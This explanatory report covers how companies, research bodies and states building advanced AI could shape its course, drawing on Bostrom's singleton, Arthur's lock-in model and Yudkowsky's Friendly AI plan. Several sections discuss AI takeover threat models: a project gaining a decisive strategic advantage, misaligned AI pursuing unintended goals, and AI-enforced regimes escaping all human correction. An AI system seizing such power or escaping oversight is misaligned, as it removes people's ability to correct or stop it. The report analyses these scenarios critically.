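# How the Institutions That Build Advanced AI Could Shape Its Course: Companies, Research Bodies and States

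## The question and the terms it needs

Several kinds of institution could build advanced artificial intelligence. A company might build it to sell, a university or charitable institute might build it as research, a government might build it for national power, and several governments might build it together. In this report, each of these is a route. Writers on the future of AI have long disagreed about which route is most likely and which is safest. The simpler underlying question is whether it matters which kind of institution builds the technology, if they could all build the same one.

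The kind of institution that builds advanced AI could affect the consequences, because somebody has to decide what to train a system to do, who may use it, and whether to halt when something looks wrong, and people in a company make these decisions under different pressures from people in a ministry. The institution would matter little if the consequences followed from the technology alone, since a program runs the same way on a bank's computers as on a ministry's. Early decisions may also be hard to undo because of lock-in (a state in which leaving the current path is too difficult for any actor to do alone). On some accounts, whoever builds advanced AI first might end up with more power than everyone else combined. How seriously to take this possibility depends on the meaning of a few terms that people often use loosely.

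### How capable, and how fast

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The words "matches" and "most" are open to dispute, and the dispute has commercial stakes. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The announcement doesn't settle whether the model meets the definition, much less what power it gives its owner.

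Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field, which is a much higher bar than AGI. An organisation with AGI has, roughly, a very large and cheap workforce, while one with superintelligence has engineers and strategists that nobody outside it can match. The more dramatic claims about world power are mostly about superintelligence.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It may be fast or slow, and the speed bears directly on how much a lead is worth. Suppose one project (a single organised effort, under one chain of command, to build the most advanced AI) is six months ahead of the next. If takeoff lasts ten years and both move at the same even pace, then on the day the leader finishes, its rival is 95% of the way there. If takeoff lasts three months, the leader finishes three months before its rival has even started. The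 lead is the same six months in both cases. (Real projects don't move at an even pace, and rivals steal, copy and hire from one another, so the sums only show the direction of the effect.)

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one project to dominate the world if it chooses. A project could therefore have such an advantage and decline to use it, or have it without knowing.

The last term, Friendly AI, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk. It means advanced AI whose designers have given it goals that benefit humanity and that stay that way. The term doesn't refer to manners, so a polite chatbot may not qualify. A system that starts out with good goals but loses them when it rewrites itself was never Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense.

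### Bostrom's singleton

The central term in this debate is "singleton", which in set theory means a set with one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency's powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

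These conditions are demanding. The United Nations has neither power. A superpower that faces a nuclear-armed rival lacks the first, however rich it is. On Bostrom's account, even a government of the whole Earth would not meet the conditions if independent space colonies lay within reach of it.

The conditions are demanding, but very different things could meet them. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. His strangest example, which has no ruler, is a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted the code and can check who else has, the holdouts do better by joining, so it spreads until everyone follows it. If the code prescribes enough to steer world society towards common goals, the code and its followers together form a singleton. Contributors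 to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describe the test loosely as whether humanity behaves roughly like one coherent agent.

A singleton also need not be uniform or intrusive. Bostrom allows that it might contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, with elected representatives setting its course. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise go unnoticed in daily life. But LessWrong's wiki page *Singleton* points out that a singleton might also obliterate civilisation on coming to power. The word therefore doesn't imply that a singleton would be good or bad, and anyone who argues for or against one should specify which kind they mean.

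All the kinds of singleton can solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom's main argument for a (good) singleton rests on this ability. In an arms race, for example, each of several powers might prefer that all of them slow down, yet none will slow down alone, because the others would overtake it. There may be no way out with many independent agencies at the top, but a single agency would have nobody to race against. Bostrom lists three further problems of the same sort: a scramble to colonise space that uses up its resources, evolutionary pressures that push life in directions nobody would want, and extreme inequality after a single state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological advantage (he names superintelligence as one source of it) and uses it against everyone else.

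The inequality case seems odd because the privileged group might itself become a singleton. Bostrom acknowledges this, but replies that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. If he is right, the order of events matters a good deal. A world that agrees on its top-level institutions before building superintelligence may end up quite different from one where a single laboratory builds it and the institutions follow.

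The main risk is that the singleton turns out to be a bad one. When a state goes bad, other forces limit the damage: more successful states overtake or invade it, some of its people leave, ideas and technology come in from abroad, and reformers can point to a neighbour that does better. A bad singleton would face none of these checks because it would have no neighbours. Bostrom adds that it might be perpetually stable if surveillance and similar technologies let it block every internal challenge. Removing outside competitors therefore ends the arms race but also removes outside correction. A good singleton could partly make up for this by keeping a variety of societies within itself, though it would then be relying on its own restraint.

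Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons is that people have moved from bands to chiefdoms to city-states to nation states, and now to regional alliances and international bodies. This seems fairly weak evidence, because none of the recent bodies has anything like the two powers in his definition, and there are more sovereign states today than in 1945. His other reason is that technology such as better surveillance would help a singleton to form, though he concedes that wider use of cryptography might hinder some types.

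He also describes how a single agency could gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI, then use its superiority to keep everyone else from catching up. This path matters most for the choice of route. Each step can fail, since the breakthrough may leak, the lead may not be decisive, or the agency may hold back. Whether they do fail depends partly on what sort of institution made the breakthrough.

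### One breakthrough in three institutions

Suppose a team of a dozen people discovers a training method that achieves the same capability with a tenth of the computing power. The mathematics does not depend on where they work.

Managers at a listed company judge the method by what it is worth. It is worth most if the company soon uses it in a product, while competitors are still paying ten times as much, so the company keeps the method secret and sells the product. The money to scale it up comes from revenue and from investors, as long as they believe in it. The managers answer to directors and shareholders, and to regulators where a law applies. Competitors notice the falling price, guess that there is a trick, and try to find it or hire away one of the dozen people who know it.

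At a university, the team publishes the method, because academics earn credit and jobs by publishing. Anyone with the hardware can soon use it, but the university itself probably doesn't have the hardware, so several better-equipped groups may well develop the idea faster than the team that discovered it. Reviewers check whether the result is true and funders check how the grant was spent, but neither has much control over how others use the paper.

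Officials at a defence agency classify the work. They want an advantage over an adversary, and if ministers agree, the budget can be very large even without any customers. A few legislators with security clearance may oversee the work, but the public can't object to it because they don't know about it. The agency may have no rival at home, but it has several abroad. A foreign government that can only guess at what a secret programme is doing has some reason to assume the worst and start its own.

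Five things vary across the three stories: the institution's aims, its resources, its secrecy, its accountability (who can correct or stop it), and the number of rivals close behind. Some of these affect others. Secrecy weakens accountability because people can't correct what they can't see, and a project that needs enormous resources will have few rivals because few institutions can fund one. The type of institution doesn't strictly determine these features. Some companies guard their methods as closely as any ministry, and a state can fund research that everyone may read. So anyone who claims that companies, or states, are the safer builders needs to explain which of the five features makes them safer and what would keep that feature in place once the stakes rise.

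### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

At present the company route is well ahead. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, companies and universities together made five, and academia alone made one. The research organisation Epoch AI selects the models by hand for advances in the state of the art, historical significance or heavy citation, so this is not a complete count, but the gap is too wide for the selection to explain. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four of the models, so at least three of those involved partners outside academia. No government agency is among the twenty most productive organisations.

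The companies are also secretive. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models and made it open source for only four. It also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of their largest systems. The listed company and the defence agency in the example are therefore more alike in their secrecy than one might expect.

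Five American developers probably have the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They are frontier laboratories, organisations that train models at or near the leading edge. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each was using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American firm Nvidia.

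| Developer | Computing power, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the first two is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with one million of these units could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) at the same time. Spending has grown accordingly. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

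OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies, and Epoch AI estimates that five of these (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. These suppliers matter as much as the laboratories to the question of whether anyone can stop, because a cloud company or chip-maker could in principle halt a project that it doesn't run.

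The cloud companies are spending sums that few states would consider for a research programme. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) uses the companies' own guidance to add up planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, or $720–740 billion in all. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) gives a slightly higher total and treats all of it as spending on AI. That overstates AI spending, since Fitzgerald attributes only about $51 billion of the $79 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter to its cloud division. Unlike defence agencies, the companies also answer to investors. After results in late October showed slowing advertising sales and an unchanged spending plan, Google's parent company lost nearly $500 billion in market value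 in a day.

China is the other large centre, with 30 of the notable models of 2025 compared with 50 for the United States. Companies do most of the visible work there too, and Epoch AI names DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba among the most notable. China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are not far behind technically. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that approached the best American ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected a Chinese laboratory to need at least another six months to do this.

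The American leaders are close to one another as well. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship releases from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, noted that Anthropic's model leads one widely used index of test results only at its most expensive setting, and that one step down the leading models tie. No public evidence, then, suggests that any project has a decisive strategic advantage today. But the index covers only released models, and a laboratory may be using a stronger one in-house. A tie now would also be little protection in a fast takeoff, where a lead of a few weeks could be enough to gain such an advantage.

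## How early choices can fix the course of a technology

If one kind of institution reaches advanced AI first, the effects of its head start might fade within a few years or become permanent. Economists have studied this question for more ordinary technologies as path dependence, which means that outcomes depend on the order of earlier events as well as on which option is best.

### A model of two competing technologies

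The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who developed it in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. It is better known from Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers choose between them one at a time, as their old machines wear out, and each choice is permanent. Type R buyers naturally prefer A, and type S buyers prefer B.

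Each technology also gets better as more people adopt it, because engineers learn from experience or users gain from being compatible with one another. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. Every buyer knows the current payoffs and picks the technology with the higher one, so nobody in the model makes a mistake. An outside observer knows everything except the order in which the buyers will arrive.

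Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for two types of buyer, R and S. R buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, S buyers value A at 8 and B at 10, and each past adoption of a technology adds 0.5 to its value for everyone. While the two technologies have similar numbers of adopters, R buyers choose A and S buyers choose B. If A has *a* adopters and B has *b*, an S buyer gets 8 + 0.5*a* from A and 10 + 0.5*b* from B, so she does better with A when *a* − *b* is more than 4. (Assume that at exactly 4, when she is indifferent, she chooses B.) Once A leads by five, S buyers choose A too, and the market is locked in because every new buyer adds to A's lead. B wins in the same way if it gets five ahead.

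Until lock-in, A's lead goes up by one when an R buyer arrives and down by one when an S buyer arrives. If the two types are equally common, this is the same as a game in which two players start with five coins each and bet one on each toss of a fair coin until one player has none left, which happens with probability one. When A leads by *d*, its chance of winning is (5 + *d*)/10, and the average number of further adopters before lock-in is 25 − *d*². This formula gives zero at a lead of five. At any smaller lead, it gives one more than the average of its two neighbouring values, because one more buyer has to arrive before the lead changes.

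| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Further adopters before lock-in, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 1 | 60% | 24 |
| 2 | 70% | 21 |
| 3 | 80% | 16 |
| 4 | 90% | 9 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 |

So lock-in is certain, takes 25 adopters on average, and is equally likely to favour either technology. The very first buyer moves the odds from even to 60:40. One market in sixteen locks in after only five purchases, because the first five buyers happen to be of the same type. (In a restatement of the model, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, indifferent buyers choose at random, which would cut the average here to about 20 and leave the starting odds alone.)

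All of this depends on technologies improving with use. Some get worse, as hydroelectric power does when each new dam has to take a poorer site than the last. If every adoption in the example subtracted 0.5, R buyers would stop choosing A once it got too far ahead, and neither technology could lead by more than five. After thousands of purchases the market would split almost evenly, whatever the order of arrival. Arthur calls such a process ergodic, meaning that its early history does not affect where it ends up.

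A and B are mirror images in the example, so neither is the worse one to win. A small change shows how a market of sensible people can settle on the worse option. Suppose every buyer values A at 10 and B at 8 at the start, and A gains 0.5 each time someone adopts it, while B gains 1 each time. The first buyer picks A, and so does everyone after him. The hundredth buyer gets 59.5 from A. He would get 107 from B if everyone before him had picked it, but nobody has, so B is still worth only 8 to him and he picks A too. At the start, subsidies totalling little more than 3 would have been enough to move buyers to B. Changing the hundredth buyer's choice would take more than 51.5. Arthur's lesson for policy is that small taxes and subsidies do nothing once a market is locked in, so a government has to act early or spend a great deal.

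Arthur deliberately kept the model simple, and some of his simplifications fit AI badly. In the model, nobody owns technology A or B, so nobody can sell at a loss to get ahead or keep a method secret. He notes that patents and trade secrets break this assumption, and frontier laboratories have many trade secrets. Arthur also assumes that the gains from adoption never level off. If they do, both technologies can survive side by side. The model shows that small early events can decide a large outcome, but we can't use it to estimate how often they do.

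### The keyboard and the reactor

The best-known real case is the keyboard most people use to type English. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. On his machine, the type struck the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see it. If a typebar jammed, the machine printed the same letter repeatedly until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. Remington, the arms manufacturer, took over the machine in 1873 and finished the layout, putting all the letters a salesman needed to type TYPE WRITER quickly in the top row.

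QWERTY's early lead was very small. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and some rivals had no typebars to jam. One rival keyboard had ten letters in its home row that were enough to write over 70% of English words. Then touch typing appeared late in the decade, and people learned it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists wanted to learn the keyboard that offices had, which in turn gave offices a reason to choose machines those typists could use. Retraining a typist was expensive, while rearranging a machine's keys was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

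David attributes the lock-in to parts that had to fit together (the keyboard and the typist's memory), costs that fell as the system spread, and investments in skill that people couldn't reverse. He adds that expectations may have magnified the early lead, since a system can win merely because buyers expect it to. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a different layout in 1932, but hardly anyone switched to it, even though David reports US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He calls his story an illustration and leaves open how much of the world works this way.

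One institution's needs set the direction of nuclear reactor design, which makes it a closer parallel to the choice between routes than the QWERTY keyboard, whose success nobody planned. Most nuclear power stations have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) argues that their dominance is largely due to the US Navy, which developed light water heavily because it wanted a reactor compact enough for a submarine. The Navy cared little about the price of the electricity, which matters most to a power company.

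According to *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* in Physics Today, the fastest way for the American government to get a civilian nuclear power station during the Cold War was to have Hyman Rickover's Navy team adapt a light-water reactor design for the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. The station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was running less than four years after work began on the site. The preference for light water spread partly through the careers of people such as Milton Shaw, who led the team and went on to direct the government's reactor development division in 1964. By then, private firms were extending the Navy's design.

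The manufacturers then bought adoption, which Arthur's model rules out. They sold complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on 14 of them, according to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). The low prices led many power companies to underestimate what a nuclear plant costs, and they ordered more without the fixed price. The real costs of the earliest plants became known only after the companies had ordered most of the plants that exist today. According to Cowan, light water was too entrenched to dislodge by the time other designs were ready for the market.

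Cowan also says that engineers consider light water inferior to other designs. This is difficult to test because nobody has built the others in comparable numbers, and designs improve as more reactors are built. The Navy's influence is better supported. A study from NREL, the American government's renewable energy laboratory, also describes the country's commercial light-water reactor as largely an outgrowth of the submarine programme. Most American power companies with nuclear plants run a descendant of the submarine reactor, although they never needed one small enough to fit in a submarine. Other countries started with different designs. Britain's first power reactors used gas and graphite, partly because the government wanted plutonium for bombs, and Canada used heavy water because it had no plant to enrich uranium.

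Institutions, like technologies, can become hard to change once they are established. David (1994) argues in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* that people can coordinate without central direction because shared experience has taught them what to expect of one another. He also argues that an organisation's channels and codes resemble long-lived equipment. Both are costly to replace. A country in which companies build the first advanced AI will accumulate contracts, regulators and habits that suit companies, and a government that later wants a different arrangement will have to work around them.

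### When path dependence is a mistake

Lewin (2001) observes in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* that QWERTY had become the standard example of path dependence by the end of the twentieth century. By then two economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, had attacked the example in a series of articles. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they re-examined the Navy's experiments and found the comparisons badly controlled. They also suspected that Dvorak, a naval officer at the time, had been involved in the experiments. A 1956 trial for the US General Services Administration contradicted the Navy's results. Typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice to recover their old speed, and further training then helped the QWERTY typists at least as much as those who had switched.

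Laboratory evidence gives some support to those who doubt that markets get locked into inferior products. In a 2009 experiment described in *Battle of the Keys* (Jane Takes On History, 2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that would stay with an inferior product and found none. They concluded that theorists worry about such lock-in more than real markets warrant. But a laboratory market lacks typing schools and users with years of practice, both of which could make switching harder. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic searches to examine QWERTY's origins and found strong support for the view that particular historical circumstances shaped it. The two findings are compatible, because those circumstances may have determined the layout without producing a bad one.

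Margolis and Liebowitz (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- In first-degree path dependence, the starting point decides the outcome, but the outcome is no worse than the alternatives. Which side of the road a country drives on is an example.
- In second-degree path dependence, people choose sensibly on what they know, regret it later, and find it too expensive to switch.
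- In third-degree path dependence, people end up with the worse option even though a better one was known and within reach at the time.

Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, and Margolis and Liebowitz argue that it rests on highly restrictive and implausible assumptions. If a better option is known and worth the cost of switching, somebody can usually make money by organising the switch. The light-water reactor seems to be mostly a second-degree case, since power companies ordered it before anyone had good cost figures.

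Their argument defends markets well, but it does less to show that early choices don't matter. A government that chose a route to advanced AI on the best evidence of 2026 and regretted it in 2040 would have made no error by this standard, but it would still be stuck with that route. Even first-degree path dependence could matter a great deal here, because two outcomes that are equally good in total can leave very different people in charge. The profit motive can also lead an entrepreneur to buy up a patent and promote a better keyboard, but nobody can end an arms race that way.

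### If the destination is fixed anyway

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture offers a more sweeping reason to think that the route doesn't matter. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. If he is right, and superintelligence is possible, somebody will build it sooner or later.

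The conjecture is compatible with everything Arthur and David describe, because it concerns capabilities and they are writing about designs. The QWERTY and Dvorak layouts are both ways to type, and light-water and heavy-water reactors both turn uranium into electricity. An observer in 1870 might have been confident that offices would one day have fast writing machines without knowing how the keys would be arranged.

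In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe describes how competition can push societies to adopt technologies that some people would rather do without. He calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Societies are free to choose, but a state that rejects a technology that makes its rivals richer or stronger may lose territory or markets to them, or it may see the danger and copy them. Either way, the technology spreads. Japan is a plausible example. Its rulers kept most foreign trade out for over two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades, the country had railways and a modern navy.

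Dafoe thinks that those who see technology as following its own course and those who see people shaping it can both be right, at different scales. A historian who follows one laboratory for five years will find arguments, accidents and personalities, while one who compares continents over five centuries will find much the same inventions spreading everywhere. A society has less room to refuse a technology the fiercer the competition it faces. This process favours technologies that improve people's lives only insofar as better lives also make a state richer or stronger.

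The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of momentum makes AI's present course look inevitable, and that the promise of imminent AGI skews the debate over its effects on society. This argument has some merit, especially given David's point about expectations. If every government believes that its rivals will build superintelligence regardless, each has a reason to hurry, which helps make the belief true. Still, a belief can be correct even if it benefits the companies that promote it, and states are in fact competing.

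Even if the same capabilities will eventually be developed, the conjecture leaves open when they arrive, in what order, and who holds them first. These differences can matter a great deal, as they did with the atomic bomb. The United States tested one in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, so with hindsight both were going to develop it. Most people would still think it mattered who did so first, and that a German bomb in 1943 would have led to a very different world.

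Timing determines which governments are in power when a technology arrives and how long they have had to prepare. Bostrom advises slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection is ready first, which only makes sense if the order of inventions matters as well as which ones are eventually made.

Ownership could even affect whether the rest of the list is ever completed. The conjecture holds only if technological effort continues, and a singleton might end that effort. In Dafoe's account, competition pushes everyone down the same path. A singleton would by definition have no competitors, so it could turn down a technology without losing anything to a rival. A world might therefore be bound to reach superintelligence, but its future after that could be very open and depend on who built it.

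### Lock-in that might never end

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, and the QWERTY keyboard layout has lasted about 150. Some philosophers and AI researchers think advanced AI could make lock-in last far longer.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most detailed version of this argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. They first explain why past regimes and ideologies have not lasted. Foreign powers intervene, people inside the regime rebel, and leaders grow old and die, leaving successors who want something else. New technologies and social changes also favour new values. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all of these causes of change, and that a regime might then have no natural end.

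An institution that wanted to fix the course of AI would have to preserve its own goals exactly. Written constitutions are short, and readers disagree about what they mean. An institution with AGI could digitally store a much more detailed specification, perhaps including AI systems that know what the founders would have said about a new case. It could protect this record by keeping several copies. If each of ten copies has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, and the institution replaces failed copies every year, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. But the failures might not be independent, because one war could destroy all ten copies. Keeping the copies far apart would reduce that risk.

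The institution would also have to carry out the goals. Human officials change their priorities, take bribes and retire, but AI systems need not age, and the institution could test them, compare them with the originals and restore them from a backup if they had changed. It would have to prevent disruption too. A regime with enough loyal AI systems to do the work of its police, army and civil service would no longer depend on the cooperation of people who might refuse. It would still need to be safe from outsiders, which would be simplest if no outsider were able to threaten it.

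Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such institutions could pursue almost any set of values, even unwise or unpopular ones, for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it would be good or that anyone will do it. *What is lock-in?* reports that Riedel, using Bostrom's term, counts values as locked in if there is an AGI singleton whose values don't change over time.

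In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly against the view that the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade unless it causes or prevents human extinction. In Forethought's summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he lists developments that could make effects last, including AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and the ability of beings to modify themselves in lasting ways.

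Several of these do not require a world government. For example, if settled star systems are easy to defend and hard to conquer, the first division of space could last with many owners and nobody in overall charge. A regime would also not have to secure the whole future at once. A group that holds power for twenty years could use that time to develop the means to hold it for two hundred, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that medicine might one day extend people's lives faster than they age. On this view, the route to AI would matter much more than Arthur's model suggests, because an arrangement that looked temporary could become permanent.

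MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that people will develop such mechanisms within our lifetimes, but says he isn't very confident. Others who take the idea seriously have had similar doubts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". A sceptic might add that the argument rests on a list of known causes of instability and an explanation of how AGI could remove each. This is a bigger problem for claims of longer lock-in, because the list comes from a few thousand years of human history and can't include causes that only appear in a society run by machines for a million years.

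Locking in the founders' values also requires AI systems that reliably do what the founders specified. If nobody knows how to build such systems, the founders could end up with machines that pursue other goals. The machines might entrench those goals just as firmly, but then the founding institution's values would matter less and whether it was careful would matter more. Founders who could preserve their values exactly might also decide not to, because they expect to learn something and want to leave room for later generations to overrule them.

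Competition is probably the biggest obstacle to permanent lock-in. A regime can't freeze its values if doing so puts it behind a rival that keeps adapting, so lock-in seems to need either one power with no serious rivals or a binding agreement among several. Neither seems likely soon. The leading laboratories can barely stay ahead of one another for a few months, and a group that wanted to fix the long-term future would first have to turn such a lead into one that nobody could close.

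## The case for a small research project aimed at a friendly singleton

In the early 2000s, a few writers concluded that a small group might gain a lead nobody could close, and that somebody should prepare to use that lead well. They wanted the first superintelligence to be Friendly. Yudkowsky developed this plan most fully and helped found a nonprofit to carry it out, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the institute's goal was to deliberately create a "seed AI", which would keep improving itself until it was more intelligent than any human.

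### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky spread the argument over several papers, but it comes to this:

1. An AI that can improve its own design could pull far ahead of every other AI and of humanity.
2. From then on, its goals would decide what happened to everyone.
3. Giving it good goals takes a kind of care that the pursuit of profit or military advantage crowds out.
4. So a dedicated group with neither aim should build such an AI before anyone else does.

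The idea of pulling far ahead rests on a comparison with a nuclear chain reaction in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Suppose each improvement to an AI lets it find *k* more on average. Counting the first, the total number of improvements is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) if *k* is less than 1. The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. When *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the process continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of hardware. An AI that had improved slowly for years could therefore start improving rapidly after one small change to its design. Nobody knows what *k* would be for a real system, or whether it would stay constant as the easy improvements ran out.

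Yudkowsky also thought that a fast mind could quickly turn thought into physical power. A machine that ran a million times faster than a person would do over 19,000 years of thinking in a week. He imagined it working out how proteins fold, ordering custom proteins from a laboratory, and using them to build molecular machinery. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely solved protein structure prediction, but this has not led to molecular factories. The route from predicting proteins to building such machinery seems longer than he suggested, though this doesn't refute him, since designing new machinery is harder than predicting a structure and AlphaFold has no goals of its own.

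A machine this powerful could be deadly without hating anyone. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of programmers who train an AI to make humans smile. The AI might end up with a goal best satisfied by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. The programmers meant well, but they didn't know how to give the machine the goal they intended.

Yudkowsky argues for a small research project over a government or treaty effort because it needs fewer people to cooperate. Giving up AI altogether requires everyone's cooperation, since one defector can ruin the plan. Legislation requires a majority, while a research project requires only enough talent and money in one place. If the first AI to cross some threshold determines the outcome, one team has to get it right only once, as long as it is first. Yudkowsky remarked that raising a hundred million dollars is hard,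 but much easier than achieving global political change.

The plan is a bet on sharp jumps in machine intelligence. In his published debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project would get so far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought such jumps likely but not certain. He argued that preparing for them would be worthwhile even if they never came, since other builders could use what the careful group had learned.

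### Why one machine, and whose goals

Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to become something very close to a singleton. In his Sysop Scenario (from "system operator"), a superintelligence acts as a kind of operating system for the whole solar system. People do as they like with their own share of it, but an attempt to turn a share into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house fails, much as an illegal operation fails on a computer.

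Yudkowsky reached this view by considering the alternative, in which each new superintelligence runs its own territory by its own rules. If attack is easier than defence, sooner or later an aggressor will appear and conquer everyone it can reach, even if most of the new AIs are good. If each new AI has a 2% chance of being an aggressor, the chance that there are none among fifty is about 36%, and among two hundred it is under 2%. If defence is easier than attack, nobody can rescue the inhabitants of a territory whose ruler tortures them. Yudkowsky thought that either case called for one system underneath all the territories. The argument about aggressors is weaker than it looks, though, because a hundred good AIs acting together might be able to contain a bad one.

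He didn't want the programmers to impose a Sysop. If many independent civilisations would be better for people, a Friendly AI was supposed to work that out and act accordingly.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, as the standard for judging what is better. He uses "volition" for what a person would choose with better knowledge. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B, his decision is A but his volition is B. Under CEV, the AI would model every living person and work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed and leave options open where they didn't.

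In judging agreement, Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, and that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. He then decided that even these rules were too much to fix in advance. CEV was only an "initial dynamic", a starting process meant mainly to find out what humanity would want in its place. That could be a constitution, a different AI, or no AI at all.

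CEV answers the obvious objection to a small project, that nobody elected a dozen programmers to decide the future of the species. Their wishes would count for no more than anyone else's. Yudkowsky tested the idea by imagining that the programmers belonged to al-Qaeda. Neither he nor they would want the other side to write its commandments into the AI, so the best advice each could give the other was to include everyone. If every sufficiently careful project would follow that advice, such projects might have little to fight over.

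He would let the programmers stop the process but not steer it. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. After a rejection, they could try a different starting point, for perhaps three attempts in all. Choosing among three options would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. He considered that tolerable, but thought that looking through sixteen designs for one they liked would be cheating.

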